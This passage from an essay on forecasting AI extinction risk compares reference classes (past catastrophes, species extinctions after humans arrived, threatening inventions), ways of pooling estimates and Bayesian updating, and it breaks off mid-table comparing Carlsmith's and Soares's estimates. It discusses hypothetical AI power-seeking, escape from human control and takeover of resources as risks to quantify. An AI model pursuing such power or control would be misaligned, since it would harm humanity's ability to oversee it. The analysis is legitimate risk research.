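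A deeper problem is that killing everyone may be a different kind of event from killing many people. Under the 1/*r* pattern, half of all catastrophes that killed at least 50% of humanity would kill all of it. Yet the last survivors would probably be the hardest to kill. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A disease passed on by contact, for example, tends to spread more slowly as its hosts become scarce. An enemy that searched for survivors would not have this limitation, but no event on Steinhardt's list involved an enemy trying to kill everyone.

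The largest events still deserve attention. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argues that for some disasters, such as wars and earthquakes, power laws imply that most of the expected harm comes from events that kill most people on earth. Steinhardt's 1/*r* pattern is a borderline case, where events that kill 10% to 100% of humanity cause about as many expected deaths as those that kill 1% to 10%. Hanson's earthquake example also shows why extrapolation is risky, since the size of geological faults limits how strong an earthquake can be.

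### How long humanity has already survived

A much longer record puts a limit on extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

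*e*^(−*μt*)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long, and at 1 in 14,000 the chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Older fossils, or the record of the whole genus *Homo*, give tighter limits.

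| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives this record a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk that gives it a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limits in the table range from about 0.01% to 0.7% over a century and cover every natural hazard, including unknown ones. The fossil record gives some independent support. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for the typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and the median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also modelled the observation selection effect and found that, in their simplest model, it could at most double the limits.

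This is hard to reconcile with the 2% per century that comes from extending Steinhardt's pattern. A species that faced a 0.02% risk every year would have less than one chance in 100 quadrillion of lasting 200,000 years. So the extended pattern can't describe the risk our ancestors faced, and it could describe the present risk only if wars, famines and epidemics now threaten humanity far more than they once did. The steeper curve is consistent with humanity's survival so far, since it gives a 67% chance of lasting 200,000 years.

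The limits hold only for risks that have stayed constant or declined. They may not hold for natural diseases, for instance, which modern travel may have made more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the limits are still informative in this case, because anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, or at least 870 times on the tightest limit.

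The long record does not limit the risk from new dangers in this way. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit in the table. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the example shows that one human invention could easily pose a greater risk than all natural hazards combined.

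### What happened to other species

People who worry about AI often compare humanity's position with that of animals after humans arrived. Steinhardt tried to measure how many of those species went extinct. A typical species has roughly a one in a million chance of going extinct each year, so about 4% of species should disappear over 40,000 years. In the Late Quaternary extinctions, between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 168 of the 493 mammal species that weighed more than 10 kilograms died out, or 34%. Steinhardt gives this as the figure for all mammals, but his table includes only those larger species.

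The largest animals were the most likely to die out. About 10% of species between 10 and 50 kilograms disappeared, compared with 79% of those over a tonne. Africa lost only 5% of its counted species, while North America and Australasia each lost about two thirds, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. Steinhardt follows a review by Koch and Barnosky, which concluded that humans started the extinctions in many parts of the world and that a changing climate affected their timing and perhaps their extent. Humans could hunt a species to extinction because they had many other foods, whereas most predators starve before they can finish off their prey.

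Freitas-Groff used this history to estimate a prior for the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. His reference class is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those already present. He considered humans alone, then averaged over all great apes or all primates, assuming that none of the others had driven any species to extinction.

| What went extinct, or is likely to | Humans alone | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
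|---|---|---|---|
| Species of very large animals, after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Genera of very large animals, after humans arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The estimates in the table range from 0.035% to 67%. His full range begins at zero because he also looked at mammals that people introduced to islands, and new plant-eaters had no effect on a bird species' chance of extinction. Each new predator raised that chance by about 0.6 percentage points.

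Hundreds of species died out, but every figure in the table comes from a single case, the spread of humans. The averages fall as the class grows only because humanity's record is divided by more species, 8 for great apes or 450 for primates. Defining "intelligent species" to include only humans has the opposite fault, because the class then contains only the one species known to have caused mass extinction.

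One argument for the narrow class is that intelligence makes a species dangerous only above some threshold. Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. That could mean intelligence alone doesn't give a species control over others, or that chimpanzees fall below the threshold. Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether the estimates are too high or too low for AI. They may be too low, because absolute intelligence may matter as well as relative intelligence. But they may be too high, because people may get to design the AI, and mammoths had no such influence over humans.

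The prior also depends on which species are counted. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species are known to have disappeared since 1900. That is under 2% of the 29,400 species in the study, though the background rate would predict only about seven. A prior based on vertebrates since 1900 would therefore be far lower than one based on giant mammals over tens of thousands of years, even though humans were much more powerful in the past century.

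### Whether technology itself is dangerous

Steinhardt argues that being new can't by itself raise a technology's risk far above the base rate. People have developed many technologies, and in his view none has caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity within a decade. He thinks we should ask whether a technology shares properties with the things that did cause catastrophes or extinctions. He groups these causes into very large natural events, novel self-replicating organisms, and coordinated groups of people who seek land, resources or power. A danger must either start at a global scale or have some way to reach it.

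On this view, engineered pathogens are dangerous because they replicate, and nuclear weapons are dangerous because their effects resemble those of a natural disaster and make the worst wars worse. AI shares several of these drivers, since it can copy itself and adapt to new data, and developers could train AI systems to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. It might also cause unemployment and political unrest. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. He left the justification for that estimate to a later post, so it doesn't follow from his historical data.

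The published version adds some reasons for optimism. Other technologies have been harmless, which should lower the prior for AI, and AI might help to prevent famines or reduce unrest by making people richer. Steinhardt gives these reasons less weight because many technologies have similar advantages, but almost none can replicate itself and coordinate in groups.

Steinhardt's claim about technology depends on what counts as a cause. The 1520 smallpox epidemic in Mexico killed 1.3% of humanity, and the virus crossed the Atlantic on European ships. Industrial weapons and railways made the world wars far deadlier. He reasonably lists these events as an epidemic and two wars, but the same list could support the claim that technology contributed to several of the largest catastrophes since 1500. He stresses elsewhere that most catastrophes had several causes. Famine, for example, probably made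 the Black Death worse.

If technology raised the rate, catastrophes should have become more common as it advanced. Steinhardt could not detect a change in their rate between 1500 and 1900. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* found no evidence of change in the size or frequency of wars over the past 200 years. A blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell finds no clear trend in the risk of death from large-scale atrocities between the 13th and 20th centuries, although death tolls before the 13th century were lower.

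These findings support Steinhardt, but not strongly. Very large events are so rare that a real change could go unnoticed, and his own test left out the twentieth century. He also mentions measuring time by doublings of the world economy, of which there were as many after 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. Of the 16 large catastrophes on his list since the year 0, four happened after 1900. We would expect one if the rate per year had been constant, and eight if the rate per doubling had been constant. Missing records from earlier centuries could explain why the actual number is above one.

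Another weakness of the argument from drivers is that Steinhardt found the drivers by looking at catastrophes. To learn how much a driver raises the risk, we would also have to count the many cases where it was present and no catastrophe followed. Most new pathogens kill few people, and most organised groups never start a major war. Computer viruses replicate themselves and have spread around the world without coming close to killing 1% of humanity. The drivers are a good guide to which dangers deserve attention, but we can't tell from Steinhardt's data whether self-replication makes a catastrophe twice as likely or a thousand times as likely.

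### From deaths to lost value

Steinhardt counted deaths and Freitas-Groff mostly counted extinct species, but Christiano's claim is about *f*. Converting a death toll into *f* requires assuming how much of the long-run future is lost when a given share of humanity dies.

Steinhardt's figures imply about an 18% chance per century of at least one catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The value of *f* then depends almost entirely on the assumption about recovery.

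| Loss of future value if a tenth of humanity dies | *f* over a century |
|---|---|
| None, because the survivors recover fully | 0% |
| 1%, from a small chance of permanent damage | 0.18% |
| 10%, in proportion to the deaths | 1.8% |
| 100%, because civilisation never recovers | 18% |

For *f* to reach 10%, such a catastrophe would have to destroy more than half of the future's value on average. History offers little support for so large a loss. The population recovered from the Black Death, and modern science and industry developed afterwards. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago may have been an even more extreme case. Steinhardt lists a 97% fall in the human population, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe this theory as controversial and note that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. If the fall happened, it is evidence that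 humanity can recover from losing nearly everyone, though not that an industrial civilisation could.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* uses "existential risk" broadly enough to include the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. That is a sensible way to define a field of study, but anyone who multiplies the probability of an existential catastrophe in this sense by the whole value of the future implicitly assumes that civilisation would never recover from a collapse.

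A low death toll doesn't guarantee a low *f* either, since a permanent dictatorship could take power without killing many people. Similarly, extinction rates in other species don't count those that survive but lose control of their future. Gorillas are not extinct, but their future depends more on people than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff therefore separately estimated the share of resources that a newly capable species takes over, which for humans includes about half of the world's land. He notes that a takeover need not be a loss, since an AI that controlled most resources could in theory increase humanity's potential.

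Even human extinction is a total loss only if whatever comes afterwards has no value. That is a natural assumption for an asteroid impact, but it is less obvious for AI, which might leave behind its own civilisation, whose value would depend on what the AI cared about. Some species also "go extinct" by gradually evolving into new ones, which Steinhardt says we might not want to call a catastrophe.

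Finally, a yearly extinction rate determines *f* only if we also know how long the rate lasts. A natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would destroy about 0.01% of the future's expected value over the next century, but 10% if it continued for 92,000 years. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, each worth the same, and nobody ever reduced the risk, it would destroy more than 99.9% of the future's value. The risk has a small *f* only if later generations learn to protect themselves, for instance by deflecting asteroids or settling other planets.

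## Choosing among reference classes

AI's chance of causing human extinction is 0.6% if we compare it with 81 past inventions that might have seemed threatening, and 50% if we compare it with the arrival of humans among the largest animals. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such figures the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the records don't show which rate applies.

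Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 19-year-old driver in a quiet village is to crash this year. Its records show that 12% of 19-year-olds crash, but only 2% of drivers in the village. The rate for 19-year-olds in the village could be above both figures, below both or between them. The insurer could look only at drivers of her age, in her village, with her model of car. If 3 of 12 such drivers crashed, the rate is 25%, but with so few drivers the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 5% to 57%. The narrowest class contains only her, and the insurer has no record for it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but several narrow classes can have reliable statistics and different crash rates.

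Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem arises for every interpretation of probability that gives people any guidance. Someone who wants her beliefs to fit the evidence still has to decide which records count. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

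According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for one individual. An insurer, for example, can check thousands of forecasts against later claims and drop the classes that predict badly, but nobody can do this for human extinction.

### The evidence for base rates

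The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo made the classic case for the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Kahneman had once been on a team writing a school curriculum, which expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up, and that none he could think of had finished in less than seven years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that when people use the inside and outside views equally well, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate.

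The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters of world events usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. His Good Judgment Project scored more than 2,000 people on their predictions and identified a group of "superforecasters" who did consistently well.

Both bodies of evidence come from questions that have many comparable past cases and are answered fairly soon. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that superforecasters did significantly worse on events more than 12 months away. Extinction over the next fifty years is a much longer-range question with no earlier cases. Expecting base rates to work as well for extinction means assuming that it belongs in the same class as elections and school curricula.

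Freitas-Groff gives other reasons for using reference classes. Most people are poor at judging probabilities close to zero, so a record of similar events can at least suggest the right order of magnitude. Reference classes can also test theories. Many arguments about AI risk include the claim that any intelligent agent will tend to acquire resources and protect itself. If so, intelligent animals should do this too, and we can check whether they do.

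### Six groups of reference classes

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates and sorted them into six groups. Five groups provide estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. The sixth, which covers governments and companies, concerns only control over resources.

| Group | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species, after a more capable one arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
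| Past threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 0.00000002% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Deaths caused by AI systems so far | 0 to 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

(For deaths caused by AI, Freitas-Groff prints a maximum of 0.104%, but that is his ten-year figure. His yearly maximum gives about 0.5% over fifty years.)

He gives the most weight to the species group, then to the other alleged threats, and far less to the rest. His overall prior for extinction by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

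The high end of the range depends mainly on the estimate for humans' effect on giant mammals. No weighting of the five averages gives more than 6.7%, so a prior of 10% or higher requires relying on particular estimates. The 58.5% for products isn't a serious alternative, because it is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, and hardly any recalls involve a disaster.

The product group also contains the lowest nonzero figure in the table. Freitas-Groff took the share of meat that producers recall, 0.021% by weight, and multiplied it by a one-in-a-million chance that a recalled product kills someone. The two extremes differ by a factor of nearly three billion, mostly because "serious defect" means something different in each. So a forecaster has to choose which outcome to count as well as which cases to compare.

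The low end comes largely from the other alleged threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological warfare. One source in this group puts the yearly chance that nuclear war causes extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2 million. Freitas-Groff expects the group's figures to be too low for AI because AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue a goal that led it to kill the survivors. He also thinks they could be too high, because the group includes only threats that researchers have been able to examine with some evidence.

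Converting these records into a risk by 2070 also required a judgement about how fast AI would change the world. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the giant mammals. If AI changes the world no faster than a new species does, almost nothing happens in fifty years. If its speed depends on how much computation it performs, fifty years could be equivalent to the whole of human history. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both.

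When Freitas-Groff posted the study on the EA Forum, a commenter suggested that we might expect to fare like the other human species that lived when *Homo sapiens* appeared. This is a closer comparison than mammoths because those species competed with us more directly for the same resources. Freitas-Groff found that of about 18 such species, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of us. That rate, roughly 6%, is close to the average for the species group. He considered the evidence too unclear to include as a separate class, but he gave the species group more weight because of it.

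His estimates for control over resources are much higher, between 5% and 60%. They draw on humanity's share of the world's land, government spending as a share of the American economy (44%), and forecasts of how much work machines could do. He interprets them as the share of the future's value that will depend on what AI systems do. People might still decide how those systems behave, so these aren't estimates of *f*. In reply to another comment, he guessed in "rough, nebulous terms" that AI would erode human autonomy over 10% of our future. He also said that his own probabilities for extinction and for control were both higher than the priors in his study.

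### Averages and geometric means

Someone with several estimates needs a rule for combining them. Suppose one reference class gives a 10% chance of extinction and another gives 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111, for the first estimate and about 0.0001 for the second. Their product is 0.0000111, and its square root is 0.0033, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%.

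The average is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the classes is the correct guide but doesn't know which. If she gives each a 50% chance of being correct, the laws of probability require a prior of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.01%, or about 5%.

The geometric mean is easier to defend when the estimates come from several people who each know something the others don't. Freitas-Groff follows Jaime Sevilla, who recommended it for this purpose in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021). It gives the same result whether people combine their estimates before or after learning something new. Suppose new evidence is ten times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. The two estimates rise to 53% and 0.1%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%, the same as applying the evidence to the combined figure of 0.3%. Averaging gives 26% if people update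 first and 35% if they combine first. To get 35% either way, people who update first must also give more weight to the estimate that made the evidence more likely.

Reference classes are more like rival hypotheses about what AI resembles than like well-informed people, which favours combining their probabilities with the arithmetic mean rather than the geometric mean. Expected value also favours the arithmetic mean. If the probability of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the expected loss is about 5% of the future's value (the arithmetic mean), not 0.3% (the geometric mean).

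Each rule is vulnerable to a different kind of bad estimate. The average depends mostly on the highest figure, so one careless high estimate can inflate it. The geometric mean is very sensitive to figures near zero. Replacing the 0.01% in the example with one in a billion leaves the average at 5% but lowers the geometric mean from 0.3% to 0.001%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other estimates were, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next lowest estimate.

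His extinction estimates for the next fifty years have an arithmetic mean of 3.75% but a geometric mean of only 0.03%. Someone who adopts 3.75% as the expected risk can assign a probability of up to 37% to the true risk being at least 10%. If she adopts 0.03%, she can assign that possibility no more than about 0.3%. Christiano's low prior therefore follows if the estimates are pooled with the geometric mean, but not if they are pooled with the arithmetic mean.

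The two groups to which Freitas-Groff gave the most weight account for most of the result. Using only these two, with 60% of the weight on species and 40% on other alleged threats, produces an average of 4.0% and a geometric mean of 0.03%, close to his figures. The next table shows how the results change with different weights.

| Weight on species | Weight on other threats | Average | Geometric mean |
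|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.3% | 0.002% |
| 60% | 40% | 4.0% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.4% | 0.12% |

The average changes by a factor of four and the geometric mean by a factor of nearly 80. So the geometric mean depends much more on weights that Freitas-Groff set partly by intuition, even though it might look like the more cautious choice.

For AI control over resources within fifty years, he reports a mean of 16% and a geometric mean of 26%, but the 26% is probably a misprint for 2.6%. Every group's fifty-year figure is no higher than its figure for AI's whole lifetime, so with the same weights, the fifty-year geometric mean can't be higher than the whole-lifetime one, which is 3.3%. His main finding still holds after the correction, since AI control is much more likely than extinction whichever mean is used.

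### Objections to the outside view

Yudkowsky complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. Someone picks a reference class, announces its base rate and dismisses every detail of the case as a rationalisation. Because base rates are supposed to feel unintuitive, the other person's doubts then seem to confirm the base rate. Freitas-Groff accepts that this is a misuse and says a reference class should begin the conversation. That is a fair reply as long as people then consider the details and are willing to revise the prior.

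A related complaint is that the method turns into "reference class tennis". One side says that AI is like past inventions, which have never killed everyone, and the other says that it is like humans arriving in Australia. They then argue about which comparison is better, as they would have without any base rates. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is probably the most useful result of the exercise. Someone who starts from a 50% chance of extinction can see that she is relying almost entirely on one episode in the history of life, and can ask whether AI resembles it. But Freitas-Groff also concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large," and the exercise doesn't settle which class fits AI best.

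In a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view". The term originally meant estimating from a reference class, but people had started to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting strange ideas as well. Research on forecasting supports the original method much better than the others, and he advised people to name the one they were using. His advice is useful for Christiano's prior, which can sound like an outside view because it ignores the details of AI. The prior doesn't use a reference class, so Tetlock's results are no evidence for it.

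### Whether AI extinction has a reference class at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject using reference classes for AI extinction as a basis for government policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Car insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past data they use, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to predict, but even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, would have resembled other withdrawals from international agreements. AI extinction is much less like any past event.

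They consider the classes people have proposed, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and conclude that none is evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. This is a strong objection to using any single base rate for the whole chain of events, but a weaker one to using base rates for particular steps. The history of other species is some evidence about what happens to a species that has lost control of its environment, though not about whether AI will escape human control.

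Without a reference class, a forecaster could use a theory, as astronomers do when they use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to calculate the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record, but they argue that no record could show who is good at judging very small risks.

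They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. If the two answer different sets of questions, identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. But nobody answers that many questions either, so their conclusion holds.

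Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, so a private donor deciding whether to fund work on AI or pandemics could agree with them and still need a prior.

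In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place AI in the same reference class as electricity and the internet, and recommend making society more resilient instead of basing policy on estimates of catastrophe. They use the comparison mainly to predict how quickly AI will spread, which the history of technology can help to answer, but a critic could still ask why AI belongs with electricity and not with the arrival of a new species.

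### How published estimates go wrong

Other risks besides AI also have weak estimates. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and rated ten estimation methods for their rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value. The ratings are informal, but every method scored low on at least one of these criteria.

The simplest method is to extrapolate from historical data. Two teams used the same basic model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A widely cited estimate for supervolcanoes is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. So people can disagree even when they have a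 historical record and a formula, much as they do when they choose different reference classes for AI.

Estimates based on the doomsday argument, which uses almost no data, range from a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century.

About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on personal opinion, including every source on AI. Such opinions can be useful, but few of the people who gave them had practised on questions with known answers. Just a few hours of this practice makes people better at judging their own uncertainty. Surveys of experts can cancel out individual errors only if the experts judge independently, but many surveys took place at conferences where people had been talking to one another.

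Beard and colleagues prefer structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. David Manheim used a related approach with specialists in infectious disease, some of whom said a natural disease could never kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. Only one still thought it impossible, and that expert now had a reason, which was that public health measures would always stop it. This seems a better use of expertise than asking for a number, though it can't make up for missing evidence.

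The precision an estimate needs depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that weighing the costs and benefits of a policy requires a fairly accurate probability, but deciding which of two risks deserves attention first may require only knowing which is more probable. Freitas-Groff's range is far too wide for weighing costs and benefits but may be adequate for ranking risks. For example, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million, or 1 in 3 million over fifty years. Even the low end of Freitas-Groff's range, 1 in 10,000, is about 300 times the fifty-year figure.

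Rowe and Beard also discuss an estimate of between 0.001% and 7% for the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They think the high upper bound is a reason to give the risk more attention, though officials might ignore such a vague estimate. Their view is sensible for nuclear war, because the weapons exist and there have been false alarms. As a general rule, it would favor dangers that are poorly understood, because the less anyone knows about a danger, the higher its upper bound can be. By that rule, an invasion by aliens, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's example, would also deserve more attention.

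## Updating the prior with arguments and evidence

Specific arguments about AI can change someone's estimate whichever reference class she starts from, and probability theory determines how strong they must be to shift it by a given amount. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

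If an AI catastrophe would destroy all of the future's value, its probability equals *f*. A probability of 0.6% means odds of 0.00604, and 10% means odds of 0.111. Raising the probability from 0.6% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 0.111 ÷ 0.00604, or about 18.

| Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 |
| 0.6% | 18 | 166 |
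| 6.3% | 1.7 | 15 |

The last two rows start from the lowest and highest of Freitas-Groff's estimates for past threatening inventions. Someone who starts at 6.3% needs only weak evidence to reach Christiano's 10%. The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's prior, the probability that a problem has an *f* of at least 10%, but there a rise from 0.6% to 10% would mean only that AI has a one-in-ten chance of being such a problem.

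A Bayes factor of 18 is common in medicine. A positive result has that Bayes factor if the test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, and it raises a 0.6% probability to just under 10%. Nobody has measured a false-alarm rate for arguments about AI, but the rate matters just as much there. If one harmless technology in 20 attracts an equally persuasive argument for catastrophe, the argument's existence can't have a Bayes factor above 20. Physicists took the possibility that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to write a report on it, but the fear faded once they had done the calculations. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore how often such fears about harmless technologies survive close examination.

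Several weaker pieces of evidence can together have the same effect as one strong piece. Four pieces with a Bayes factor of 2 each have a combined factor of 16, provided that each factor is still 2 once the other evidence is known. A person also has to avoid counting evidence that is already in her prior. Freitas-Groff chose his 81 inventions because he could tell a story in which each threatened humanity, so being able to tell such a story about AI is not additional evidence. Only features that set AI apart from the other inventions count, such as the possibility that it will pursue its own goals.

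### When the argument may be unsound

Suppose a safety report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument's soundness, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

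If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the total probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. An influential argument that the Brookhaven collider would not produce dangerous strangelets put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but it needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000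 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates, and Ord and colleagues note that it lowers very high ones in the same way. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a person thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being sound and would estimate 0.5% if it weren't. Her overall estimate is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 10.4%.

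| Chance that the argument is sound | Estimate if the fallback is 0.5% | Estimate if the fallback is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% |
| 80% | 40% | 41% |

The fallback contributes only 0.4 of the 10.4 percentage points, but the prior also limits how confident she could have been in the argument to begin with. If she gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.5% before examining the argument, she can't have given the argument more than a 1% chance of being sound, because a 1% chance of a 50% risk already adds up to 0.5%. With a prior that low, she needs strong evidence that the argument is sound, with a Bayes factor of about 25, to raise that 1% to 20%.

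A thorough search for mistakes could supply evidence of that strength. If critics find the flaw in 24 of every 25 unsound arguments, then surviving their criticism is evidence that an argument is sound, with a Bayes factor of up to 25. This is much harder to claim for the arguments about AI, because well-informed people still disagree about whether critics have already found serious flaws in them.

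The fallback, meaning the risk estimate used if an argument is unsound, need not equal the original prior either, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion that other arguments may support. If two independent arguments each imply a 50% risk and each has a 20% chance of being sound, there is a 36% chance that at least one is sound. With a fallback of 0.5% if both are unsound, the estimate rises from 10.4% with one argument to about 18% with two, even if the implied risk is still only 50% when both are sound. Arguments that share an assumption, such as that advanced AI will make long-term plans, give less support because they would all be unsound if that assumption were false.

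### Saving throws

Christiano thought that the arguments about AI fall well short of certainty, mainly because a catastrophe might not happen for several reasons. There may be no real alignment problem. If there is one, people may cope with it as it arises, or researchers may solve it in theory beforehand. If neither happens, people may still choose not to build AI systems that would destroy what they value. He also told AI Impacts that even an unaligned AI would probably be "not that bad", though he said this was only a small part of his reasoning.

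If four saving throws each have an independent 50% chance of failing, all four fail about 6% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all fail or none does, the figure is 50%. The true figure is probably between these. For example, suppose humanity has an even chance of being competent. If it is, each saving throw fails 20% of the time, and if it isn't, each fails 80% of the time. Each still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but all four now fail about 21% of the time.

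Christiano also thought that partial success in several of the saving throws might together be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose each of the four is equally likely to supply none, half or all of what is needed. The catastrophe then happens 20% of the time if one of them has to succeed completely, but 6% of the time if two halves are also enough. Partial success could therefore offset much of the risk that correlation adds, although an intermediate understanding of AI might also encourage people to build systems they can't control.

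He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of solving it on paper in advance at one in three or more. If these are independent, there is up to a 44% chance that a problem exists and isn't solved on paper in advance. To bring this down to a 10% loss, the later saving throws would have to prevent more than three quarters of the remaining damage, which is a lot to expect of trial and error and voluntary restraint.

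Saving throws also overlap with the prior. Earlier inventions proved harmless partly because people took precautions, so a low base rate from that record already reflects some successful saving throws. Multiplying a 0.6% prior by the 6% chance that four saving throws fail therefore counts part of the effect of precautions twice.

### Chains of premises

Another approach is to list the steps that lead to catastrophe and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith (2022) does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power. Nate Soares of MIRI assigned very different probabilities to the same six steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

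| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
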